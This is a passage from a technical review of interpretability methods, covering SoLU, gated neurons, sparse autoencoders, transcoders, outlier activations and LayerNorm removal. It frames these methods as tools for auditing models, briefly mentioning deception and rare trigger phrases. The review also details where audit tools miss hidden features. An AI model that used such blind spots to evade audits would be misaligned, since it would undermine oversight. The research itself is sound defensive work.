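The exponential still favours large values over small ones within the same vector. The researchers therefore propose that SoLU models have two tiers of features. When any feature aligned with a neuron is active, it dominates. When no such feature is active, LayerNorm amplifies the features that SoLU suppressed, and these can affect the output. An auditor who looks at neurons before the LayerNorm, as the raters did, would see only faint activity from this second group.

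To check this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to that description after the LayerNorm than before it. Hidden features would produce this pattern, but the test covered only one neuron and wasn't blinded.

The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood many more features than before. But they acknowledged that the remaining features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone could mistakenly believe they had understood them all. They later became more pessimistic about the ratings, which considered only a neuron's strong firings. Further experiments suggested that these are a poor guide to what its weaker activity means, at least once designers optimize for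 the measure. They came to think the measure was probably unsuitable for choosing between architectures. This weakens the main evidence for SoLU, since the hidden features are expected to appear in the weak activity that the ratings ignored.

### Does equal loss mean the information went somewhere?

Critics of SoLU turned this worry into a general argument:

1. If superposition is real, a network stores more features than it has neurons because doing so lowers the loss.
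2. A SoLU model of the same size reaches the same loss, so it must use roughly as many features.
3. It can't give each of them its own neuron, so the rest must be stored somewhere less visible.

Researchers concluded that making a model readable should either reduce its performance or require extra neurons. Some feared that keeping only the methods that make models look readable without either drawback may select models whose important computation takes place where those methods can't detect it.

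The 30–50% penalty fits this argument well. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed distributed features and recovered when LayerNorm could amplify them again. Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

But the second step isn't always true, because networks with equal loss can work very differently. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers. They called a neuron monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single feature, if

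$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h_i(F_j))} > 0.999,$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is neuron $i$'s activation when only feature $j$ is present. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss whether most of their neurons were monosemantic or most were not. The outcome depended on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two.

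The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably helped them ignore faint interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues could therefore steer training towards readable solutions by starting all biases near −1. Neurons with such biases don't fire at first, so they used weight decay to shrink the biases until training could begin, and turned it off halfway through training. This made networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, without increasing the loss.

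This is a counterexample to the claim that making neurons readable always worsens performance, but it supports the critics' claim that doing so may require extra neurons. The networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas language models seem to have fewer neurons than features, which is the main reason superposition is a problem. Making the network sparse to reduce the computation for the extra neurons raised the loss substantially. Even the most readable networks still had about 64 neurons that responded to many features. Jermyn and colleagues stopped testing SoLU without a clear result because the networks behaved so differently.

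*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* points out that most earlier toy experiments had used only ReLU, and that other functions give a network different ways to use superposition. Informal follow-up tests of 26 other functions found large differences in the amount of superposition but only small differences in loss. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that two networks store their features in the same way, but better evidence that a network still has the information it needs. In a SoLU network, that information is probably in the weak activations.

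### SoLU models in later research

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the information in SoLU and GELU models more directly by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. The experiment trained only a linear map between the two residual streams and measured how much performance dropped. In models with three and four layers, feeding SoLU layers into GELU layers always hurt performance more than the reverse. This suggests that GELU layers depend on information that SoLU layers don't supply in a linearly readable form. Ordinary benchmarks don't easily reveal this difference, so models with similar scores can still represent different information.

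Researchers also tested automated interpretation on SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used one with six layers of 3,072 neurons each, because its neurons should be easier to explain. The method started from the 20 examples that activated each neuron most, so it had the same problem with strong firings. A survey, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), says that this line of work produced explanations for many more neurons but is limited to an uncommon type of model and fails on the more complex neurons in later layers.

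SoLU's developers later concluded that encouraging sparse activations isn't enough to prevent polysemantic neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that constraining one part of a network, as SoLU does, may not remove the incentive to compress features. It gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

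### Gated neurons in current models

Developers adopted a different activation function, SwiGLU, because it improves performance. According to *Prox* (2026), it is the most widely used gated variant in modern language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) also lists DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 as models that use it. Google's Gemma models use a similar function, GeGLU.

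SwiGLU's multiplication of two inputs helps massive activations grow and also changes how an auditor should read a neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes each neuron by three weight vectors. For a normalized input $x$, the activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$, and the neuron adds that multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. SiLU is close to ReLU, so the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the second factor sets the activation's strength and sign. If the gate's input is 3, the activation is 5.7 when the second factor is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. An ordinary ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but an auditor who collects only the largest positive activations of a SwiGLU neuron could miss half of what it does.

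The sign and size of the activation are also partly arbitrary. Reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses every activation of the neuron, and doubling $w_{\text{in}}$ while halving $w_{\text{out}}$ doubles every activation, but neither changes the neuron's effect on the stream. To compare how strongly neurons affect the stream, an auditor should multiply each activation by the length of $w_{\text{out}}$.

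*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts gated neurons into six classes by how closely their three weight vectors align. A "depletion" neuron, for instance, removes from the residual stream the direction that its gate detects. A neuron's class describes what it does to a direction, but an auditor still has to find out what that direction represents.

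SwiGLU neurons don't compete as SoLU neurons do, so the function has no built-in penalty for spreading a feature over several of them.

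## Do aligned coordinates help an auditor?

Alignment with the coordinates matters to an auditor only if the auditor's tools depend on the coordinates. The auditor can test a tool for this by rotating the activations, adjusting the tool to match, and seeing whether its result changes.

### Which tools depend on the axes

Suppose a rotation $R$ turns every activation vector $x$ into $Rx$. A linear probe scores $x$ by the dot product $w\cdot x$. If the auditor rotates the probe as well, the score is $(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x$, as before. A steering vector $v$, which someone adds to activations to push the model towards a behaviour, becomes $Rv$, and $Rx+\alpha Rv$ is the rotated version of $x+\alpha v$. A sparse autoencoder computes

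$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,$$

where $\phi$ sets all but a few feature strengths to zero. Replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $RW_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ by $Rb$ leaves every feature strength in $z$ unchanged. The reconstruction becomes $R\hat x$, and its error has the same length as before.

An auditor who reads coordinate 17 can't adjust in this way, because after the rotation coordinate 17 is a mixture of all the old coordinates.

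| Tool | Does a rotation change the result? |
|---|---|
| Reading, zeroing or patching one coordinate | Yes |
| Ranking coordinates by size or attribution | Yes |
| Giving each coordinate its own scale | Yes |
| Linear probe with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights | Yes |
| Linear probe with no penalty, or a penalty on its length | No |
| Steering vector | No |
| Cosine similarity between two vectors | No |
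| Patching a whole vector | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Not in principle |

The last entry needs a qualification. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) points out that rotating a trained sparse autoencoder gives an equivalent one, but training a new one on rotated activations may not. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders with Adam, whose steps depend on the axes.

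Aligned coordinates in the residual stream help an auditor who reads, ranks or patches them individually, but do little for one who relies on probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

In an MLP, the activation function fixes the neurons' axes. If the model's features lie along those axes, an auditor can work with the neurons directly, without training a dictionary such as a sparse autoencoder. That would save a lot of computation. Each sparse autoencoder in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Using the neurons would also avoid a reliability problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared just 30% of their features.

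### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons can replace learned features in circuit finding. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs an unfinished sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", with a version whose subject has the other number. The score $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit $C$, and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs:

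$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when every unit is set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should lower the same ratio to 0.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP block's output. This is close to a direct test of whether aligned axes help, because the output is the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix. It contains no information that the neurons lack, but its coordinates are those of the residual stream. The matrix also compresses 14,336 neurons into 4,096 coordinates, so the choice of axes isn't the only difference.

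When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, a standard attribution method that averages gradients over several steps, sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The difference disappeared when they used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalization factor and part of the activation function as constants, so most of the model becomes linear. A gated neuron is then a product of two linear functions, $f(x)=s\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$, where $s$ is a constant. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x\cdot\nabla f = 2f$, which counts the neuron's effect twice, so RelP halves the gradient there.

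With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results, more than the round figure of 100 in the paper's abstract. Neurons were also competitive with sparse autoencoders in two Gemma 2 models.

Agreement is a simple grammatical task, so the researchers also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In a set of 50 similar questions, scaling one neuron in layer 23 changed most answers from the capital to the state.

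The interventions support the descriptions of these groups, but most of the 257 neurons remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Learned features that copy neurons

A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP block's output from its input using a wide layer of sparse features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

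They treated each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. If the gate's input $g$ is large, the activation is close to $gu$, where $u$ is the neuron's other input. Since

$$4gu=(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2,$$

the neuron has large positive activations for inputs along $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{in}}$ and large negative ones for inputs along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{in}}$.

Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with input and output directions that each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. These "neuron features" typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but were much rarer in early layers.

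A transcoder is trained only on the block's input and output, so its objective doesn't specify which axes the neurons use. If it still learns to copy neurons, that is good evidence that neurons are natural units of the block's computation. It is weaker evidence that people can understand them, because copying neurons may just be an efficient way to imitate a function made of neurons.

The other features were less reliable. Two 32,000-feature transcoders, trained from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Transcoders with a million features still shared only 22,000, close to the 20,480 combinations of neuron and sign in that layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the real block respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron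 features alone, but only 0.05 for the other features.

They then built a simplified model that kept only the most active neurons for each token. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the output. With the map, the simplified model matched the original's predictions more closely than a transcoder did, although it reconstructed the block's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on predictions. An auditor would still have to train the map to get this accuracy from neurons, but the map is far smaller than a dictionary.

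Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features in an automated test that used only their strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when the test also included weaker activations, the same weakness that undermined the SoLU ratings.

Transcoders also did much better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons had still scored 0.988 out of 1 at telling the phrase apart from other text, so a high detection score doesn't show that a neuron represents a concept. Gemma 3 4B also translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that responded to unrelated things as well, while some transcoder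 features combined two to four neurons to represent red more cleanly.

An auditor looking for a rare trigger phrase might therefore still need a dictionary. The study used only automated measures of interpretability. Its main results cover models of up to 27 billion parameters that use all their MLP neurons for every token, whereas many leading open models send each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks. In a preliminary test on one such model, neurons matched the phrases in 20.1% of cases.

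### Searching for groups of neurons

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without specifying a task:

1. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million text prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, measured by activation times gradient.
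2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They divided this network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested each group on another 10 million prompts. Removing the group had to change the next-token prediction substantially. Keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly intact.

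The clearest example is a group of six neurons in six layers that makes the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and removing all but four of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers gave only 0.053. The test always kept those four, which are influential on a large share of all prompts.

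In one group of six neurons, removing any one had almost no effect because the others compensated. An auditor who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of prompts, a single group explained twelve or more layers. Even then, it covered only those layers at the last token of the prompt, and the rest of the model stayed intact.

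Most of what the method found was also simple. Common phrases made up 31.3% of the explained prompts that the researchers classified, while retrieval and computation made up 2.9%. These figures are not an upper limit, since the method can miss groups and ignores computation at earlier tokens. But the findings of Shilov and colleagues give an auditor little reason yet to expect something like deception to be confined to a few neurons.

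### Outliers distort similarity scores

Outliers can interfere with tools that don't depend on the axes. Cosine similarity, for example, divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so rotating both vectors in the same way doesn't change it. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated tokens each have 999 coordinates of size 1 with random signs, and both have a value of 100 on the same remaining coordinate. Their dot product is about 10,000 and each squared length is 10,999, so their similarity is about 0.91.

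*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few coordinates can dominate the similarity scores between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two of XLNet's layers, a single coordinate supplied over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Leaving out the final layer's dominant coordinate changed the similarity scores so much that the new scores shared only 2.8% of their variance with the old ones.

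Zeroing coordinates one at a time showed that the ones that most affected similarity weren't the ones that most affected predictions. An auditor relying on similarity scores could therefore wrongly conclude that later layers had lost information about meaning.

Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation largely fixed the problem, and the scores then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. This works well because alignment puts each outlier on a single coordinate, which can be rescaled separately. In a rotated model, an auditor would first have to find the outlier's direction.

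### Outliers in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can suffer from dead features, which never activate and so waste part of the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of them to coordinates that stay large at every token. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. The input to a feature with encoder weights $w$ is, before any biases,

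$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is negative enough, the second can never make the total positive, and the feature is dead before training starts. For randomly chosen weights, the probability of this is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the coordinates' standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The constant $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens, because the largest of that many Gaussian values is usually about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. The formula gives almost no dead features at $\gamma=1$, about 30% at $\gamma=8$, and close to 50% for very large $\gamma$. More features die if only the few strongest may activate at each token.

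Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of these initial death rates well (a rank correlation of 0.82). Subtracting $\mu$ before training removes the constant term. For AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, this cut dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On the protein model ESM3, a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features and the correction captured 100 known biological concepts, more than the 73 captured by one with 8,192 features and no correction. Dead features are mainly a problem in protein and image models, though. Simon and colleagues could train a sparse autoencoder with no dead features on every language model they tried.

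For language models, the bigger problem is misleading scores. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of all variance along one direction in the middle layers. Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance it fails to reconstruct. If $p$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, this score is

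$$U = p\,U_{\text{dominant}}+(1-p)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U\approx(1-p)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. One trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33.0% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the information about the text presumably lies.

Massive activations also distort importance rankings, which order features by how much the loss rises when each is set to zero. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run with a different seed, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected to have no match if the 50 were chosen at random.

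Suppose the dominant direction is $(1,0)$. One feature along $(1,0)$ can reconstruct it, but so can two features along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose second coordinates cancel. A sparse autoencoder that limits only the number of active features can learn either solution, depending on the seed. If it learns the pair, zeroing one feature leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes an arbitrary feature look important.

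Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the sparse autoencoder and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An auditor who already has a sparse autoencoder can get a similar benefit by excluding features that overlap with the dominant direction. The corrected ranking helped more in some models than in others. When they used its features to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from zero to 31.9% in Pythia 1.4B, but only to 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

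Outliers explain only part of the instability that Paulo and Belrose reported, since 44–68% of all features had a match even after the repair.

Leaving out the first token, as *Gemma Scope* did, helps in some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Another option is whitening, which rescales activations to have equal variance in every direction. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) reports that whitening raised accuracy by 7.3% on a test of how well a few features detect known concepts. When Delisle and Tan tried it on Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but more than doubled the total error.

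All of this damage comes from how large the outliers are along some direction, whether or not that direction is a coordinate axis. A *QuaRot*-style rotation can bring a model's kurtosis close to 3 without making its sparse autoencoders any more reliable. Training methods that prevent these outliers from forming could help.

### An outlier coordinate with a meaning

Some outlier coordinates carry information about the text. In one GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates, coordinate 275 had the largest average size just before the unembedding matrix. The weights applied to it suggest it represents uncertainty. If the final vector lies entirely along the negative side of this coordinate, the model predicts each token roughly as often as it occurs in ordinary text, which is a sensible guess when the context offers no clues. Neurons can make the coordinate more negative in ambiguous contexts and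 less negative when the next token is clear.

Coordinate 275 seems to have gained its role by chance. The word "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and its random initial embedding had an extreme value of −3.7 on this coordinate. In the first training step, tokens that often follow "the" developed negative output weights on the same coordinate. The MLP blocks then pushed nearly all tokens in the same direction, which reinforced the pattern.

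Two other coordinates also contributed. Coordinate 360 favours tokens that start a document, and coordinate 573 favours tokens that continue a word. Together, the three coordinates predicted token frequencies with a loss of 7.73, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess and 7.66 for a perfect match. Inspecting single coordinates was therefore a good way to find the mechanism, but the full concept is a direction that combines all three.

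This evidence comes from only 600 training steps. The model also had no output bias, which would normally store token frequencies, so other models may rely less on such a coordinate.

### No direct comparison of training methods

Ideally, a researcher would train the same language model with several optimizers or normalization layers and compare how easy the resulting models are to audit. A literature search found no study that does this and measures the quality of sparse autoencoders, ratings of neurons or the size of circuits.

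The closest comparison of optimizers involves training the tool rather than the model. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) trained a small variant of the sparse autoencoder with SGD and Adam, in 24 runs covering a range of learning rates. At the highest rate, Adam's loss was nearly 50% lower than SGD's. Linear probes still worked about equally well on both sets of features, so a lower training loss is not a reliable sign of better features.

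The closest evidence about changing the model comes from Delisle and Tan, who tested the image model DINOv2 with and without registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Registers cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 96.2% to about 4%. A sparse autoencoder's total error then nearly matched its error outside the dominant direction. Preventing outliers made the total error a better measure of the error outside that direction in this case, but the comparison doesn't show that the features became easier to understand.

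AdamW's sparser activations might lead to smaller neuron circuits than Muon's, but nobody seems to have checked. The agreement test that Arora and colleagues used could check this with little compute, since it doesn't require training sparse autoencoders. A researcher could run it on two models trained to the same loss, one with each optimizer, and compare how many neurons each circuit needs to reach the same faithfulness.

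## Removing LayerNorm to make attribution exact

Normalization divides the residual stream by a number computed from the whole stream, so each component's effect on the output depends on all the others. This problem for auditors is separate from those caused by outliers and coordinate axes. Some researchers have responded by removing the normalization layers from trained models.

### Why contributions don't add up

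The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, and the unembedding matrix is linear. Without the final LayerNorm between them, each token's score (its logit) would also be a sum with one term per component, and an auditor could read off which heads favoured a token such as "Paris". The neighbouring matrices can absorb the norm's learned scales and mean subtraction, but not its division by the standard deviation.

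In a simple example, the stream has two coordinates and a simplified norm divides the stream vector by its length. The correct token's logit is the first coordinate after the division. Component A writes $(3,0)$ and component B writes $(3,8)$, so the stream is $(6,8)$, its length is 10 and the logit is 0.6.

The usual approximation, direct logit attribution, fixes the scale at 10 and divides each component's first coordinate by it. The alternative is to delete a component and recompute the length. Deleting A leaves a stream of $(3,8)$ and a logit of 0.35, while deleting B leaves $(3,0)$ and a logit of 1.

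| Component | Contribution with frozen scale | Drop in the logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | −0.15 |

With a frozen scale, the contributions add up to the logit, but B appears to increase the token's logit even though removing B would also increase it. The true effects of removal don't add up to the logit.

In a real model, one head barely changes the length of the stream, so freezing the scale might seem harmless. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula that shows why it isn't. If replacing a head's output changes the scale from $S$ to $S'$ and changes the head's frozen-scale contribution by $\Delta c$, the logit changes by

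$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c,$$

provided no later component reacts. The first term multiplies the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is then $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the frozen scale predicts.

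Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, changes in LayerNorm's scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

### Neurons that work through the scale

Freezing the scale misleads most when a component's main effect is to change it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP block that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. This makes the residual vector longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits together. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token.

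The researchers set each neuron to its average activation, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen. For randomly chosen neurons, the results were about the same. For six of these confidence neurons, called entropy neurons in the paper, freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the measured effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Similar neurons exist in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B.

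Freezing the LayerNorm scale is sometimes better than recomputing it. Deleting a component can leave the residual stream with a length that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting change in the logits is then a poor measure of what the component does. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the norm as one way to avoid this. Unless the model has no norms, the auditor has to decide whether the error from freezing the scale or the error from recomputing it matters more.

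### Fine-tuning the norms away

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each token's own standard deviation $\sigma$ with a constant $\bar\sigma$, the average over some sample texts:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

The new version is linear apart from a constant shift, so the next matrix can absorb it. Making the change everywhere at once destroyed the model. Heimersheim therefore removed the norms gradually while continuing to train GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a public imitation of its original training data. The most successful run used steps of about half a million tokens:

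1. Train for 200 steps with all norms in place.
2. Fix the scale of the norms before the MLP blocks, one layer every 20 steps.
3. Do the same for the inputs to the attention queries and keys.
4. Fix the scale for the inputs to the attention values, one layer every 30 steps. These were more sensitive, which is why Heimersheim split each attention norm in two.
5. Fix the scale of the final norm at step 1,040.
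6. Remove the special cases. The first token and end-of-text markers have much larger standard deviations, so they had kept a separate constant until this point.

Most runs took about 1,000 steps, or two hours on one A100 graphics processor. The best model's loss on OpenWebText was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of this size is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

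Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes. They kept the order of removal but changed how they stabilized training, because gradients exploded in the two largest models. Standard deviations drift during fine-tuning, so they recomputed the average for each batch and fixed it only when they removed the norm. For the two largest models they used a running average over batches. They also added a term to the loss,

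$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

which pulls the standard deviation of every token before the final norm towards $\hat\sigma$, the average over ordinary tokens. This replaced the special constants. Removing those at the end had almost always ruined the model, according to the team's online account of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

The table compares each model without LayerNorm to one that was fine-tuned for just as long but kept LayerNorm. The filtered Pile excludes texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

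| Model | Fine-tuning steps | GPU-hours | Rise in loss, OpenWebText | Rise in loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 3.5 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 8 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 800 | 26 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Loss on the filtered Pile rose more when measured against the original models, by 0.03 to 0.10, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText worsened predictions on the Pile even with the norms in place. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap between norm-free and ordinary models.

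The norm-free GPT-2 XL also failed seriously on a few inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, its mean loss was 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high mean. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million.

### Why the final norm is hard to remove

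*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) offers a reason for such extreme confidence. Without a final norm to cancel the change, doubling the length of the last vector doubles every logit. If there are only two possible tokens and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, its probability is 0.88, and doubling the logits raises this to 0.98. Training can therefore lower the loss on tokens the model already gets right just by making the logits larger.

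Their remedy is a loss term that holds the vector's length near a fixed target. The target of Baroni and colleagues moves with each batch, so it doesn't hold the overall scale in place. Kanavalau and colleagues also replaced the removal schedule with a single gate $g$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 in all the selected norms at once:

$$g\,\mathrm{norm}(x) + (1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a constant chosen to match the norm's average effect, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. (For GPT-2, the second term also subtracts the average.) Removing every norm this way raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.056 for GPT-2 Small and 0.051 for XL, but did not raise it for Large. The XL model's loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.65, so it avoided the collapse.

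The researchers prefer to remove every norm except the final one, since this is more stable and still makes a small model generate text up to 18% faster. The speedup gives developers a practical reason to remove those norms. But the final norm is the one that makes direct logit attribution inexact, so an auditor would gain much less from this version.

### What improved and what didn't

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution for every attention head of GPT-2 Small with the true effect of subtracting the head's output and recomputing the norm. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned model with norms and zero in the norm-free model. The zero follows from the algebra, so the 49% is more informative. However, subtracting a head's whole output changes the normalization scale more than replacing it with a typical output would,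 so other tests might find a smaller error.

Direct attribution covers only what a component writes straight to the output. To trace effects through later layers, researchers often use attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching a component. They had expected normalization layers to be a major source of error in these estimates. A normalization layer's output doesn't change when its input vector gets longer, so the gradient along that vector is zero, and the estimate misses part of any large patch in that direction.

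Baroni and colleagues found that attribution estimates were about as inaccurate in a model without LayerNorm as in the ordinary model. They tested this by patching the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The remaining error presumably comes from attention and the MLP activation functions, which are still nonlinear.

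RelP, the attribution method that made neuron circuits competitive with sparse autoencoder features, improves these estimates without retraining. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the same kind of prompt in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP freezes other nonlinear steps as well as the norm's scale, so we can't tell from this result which of them matters most. An auditor who wants better estimates of indirect effects should probably try RelP before removing norms.

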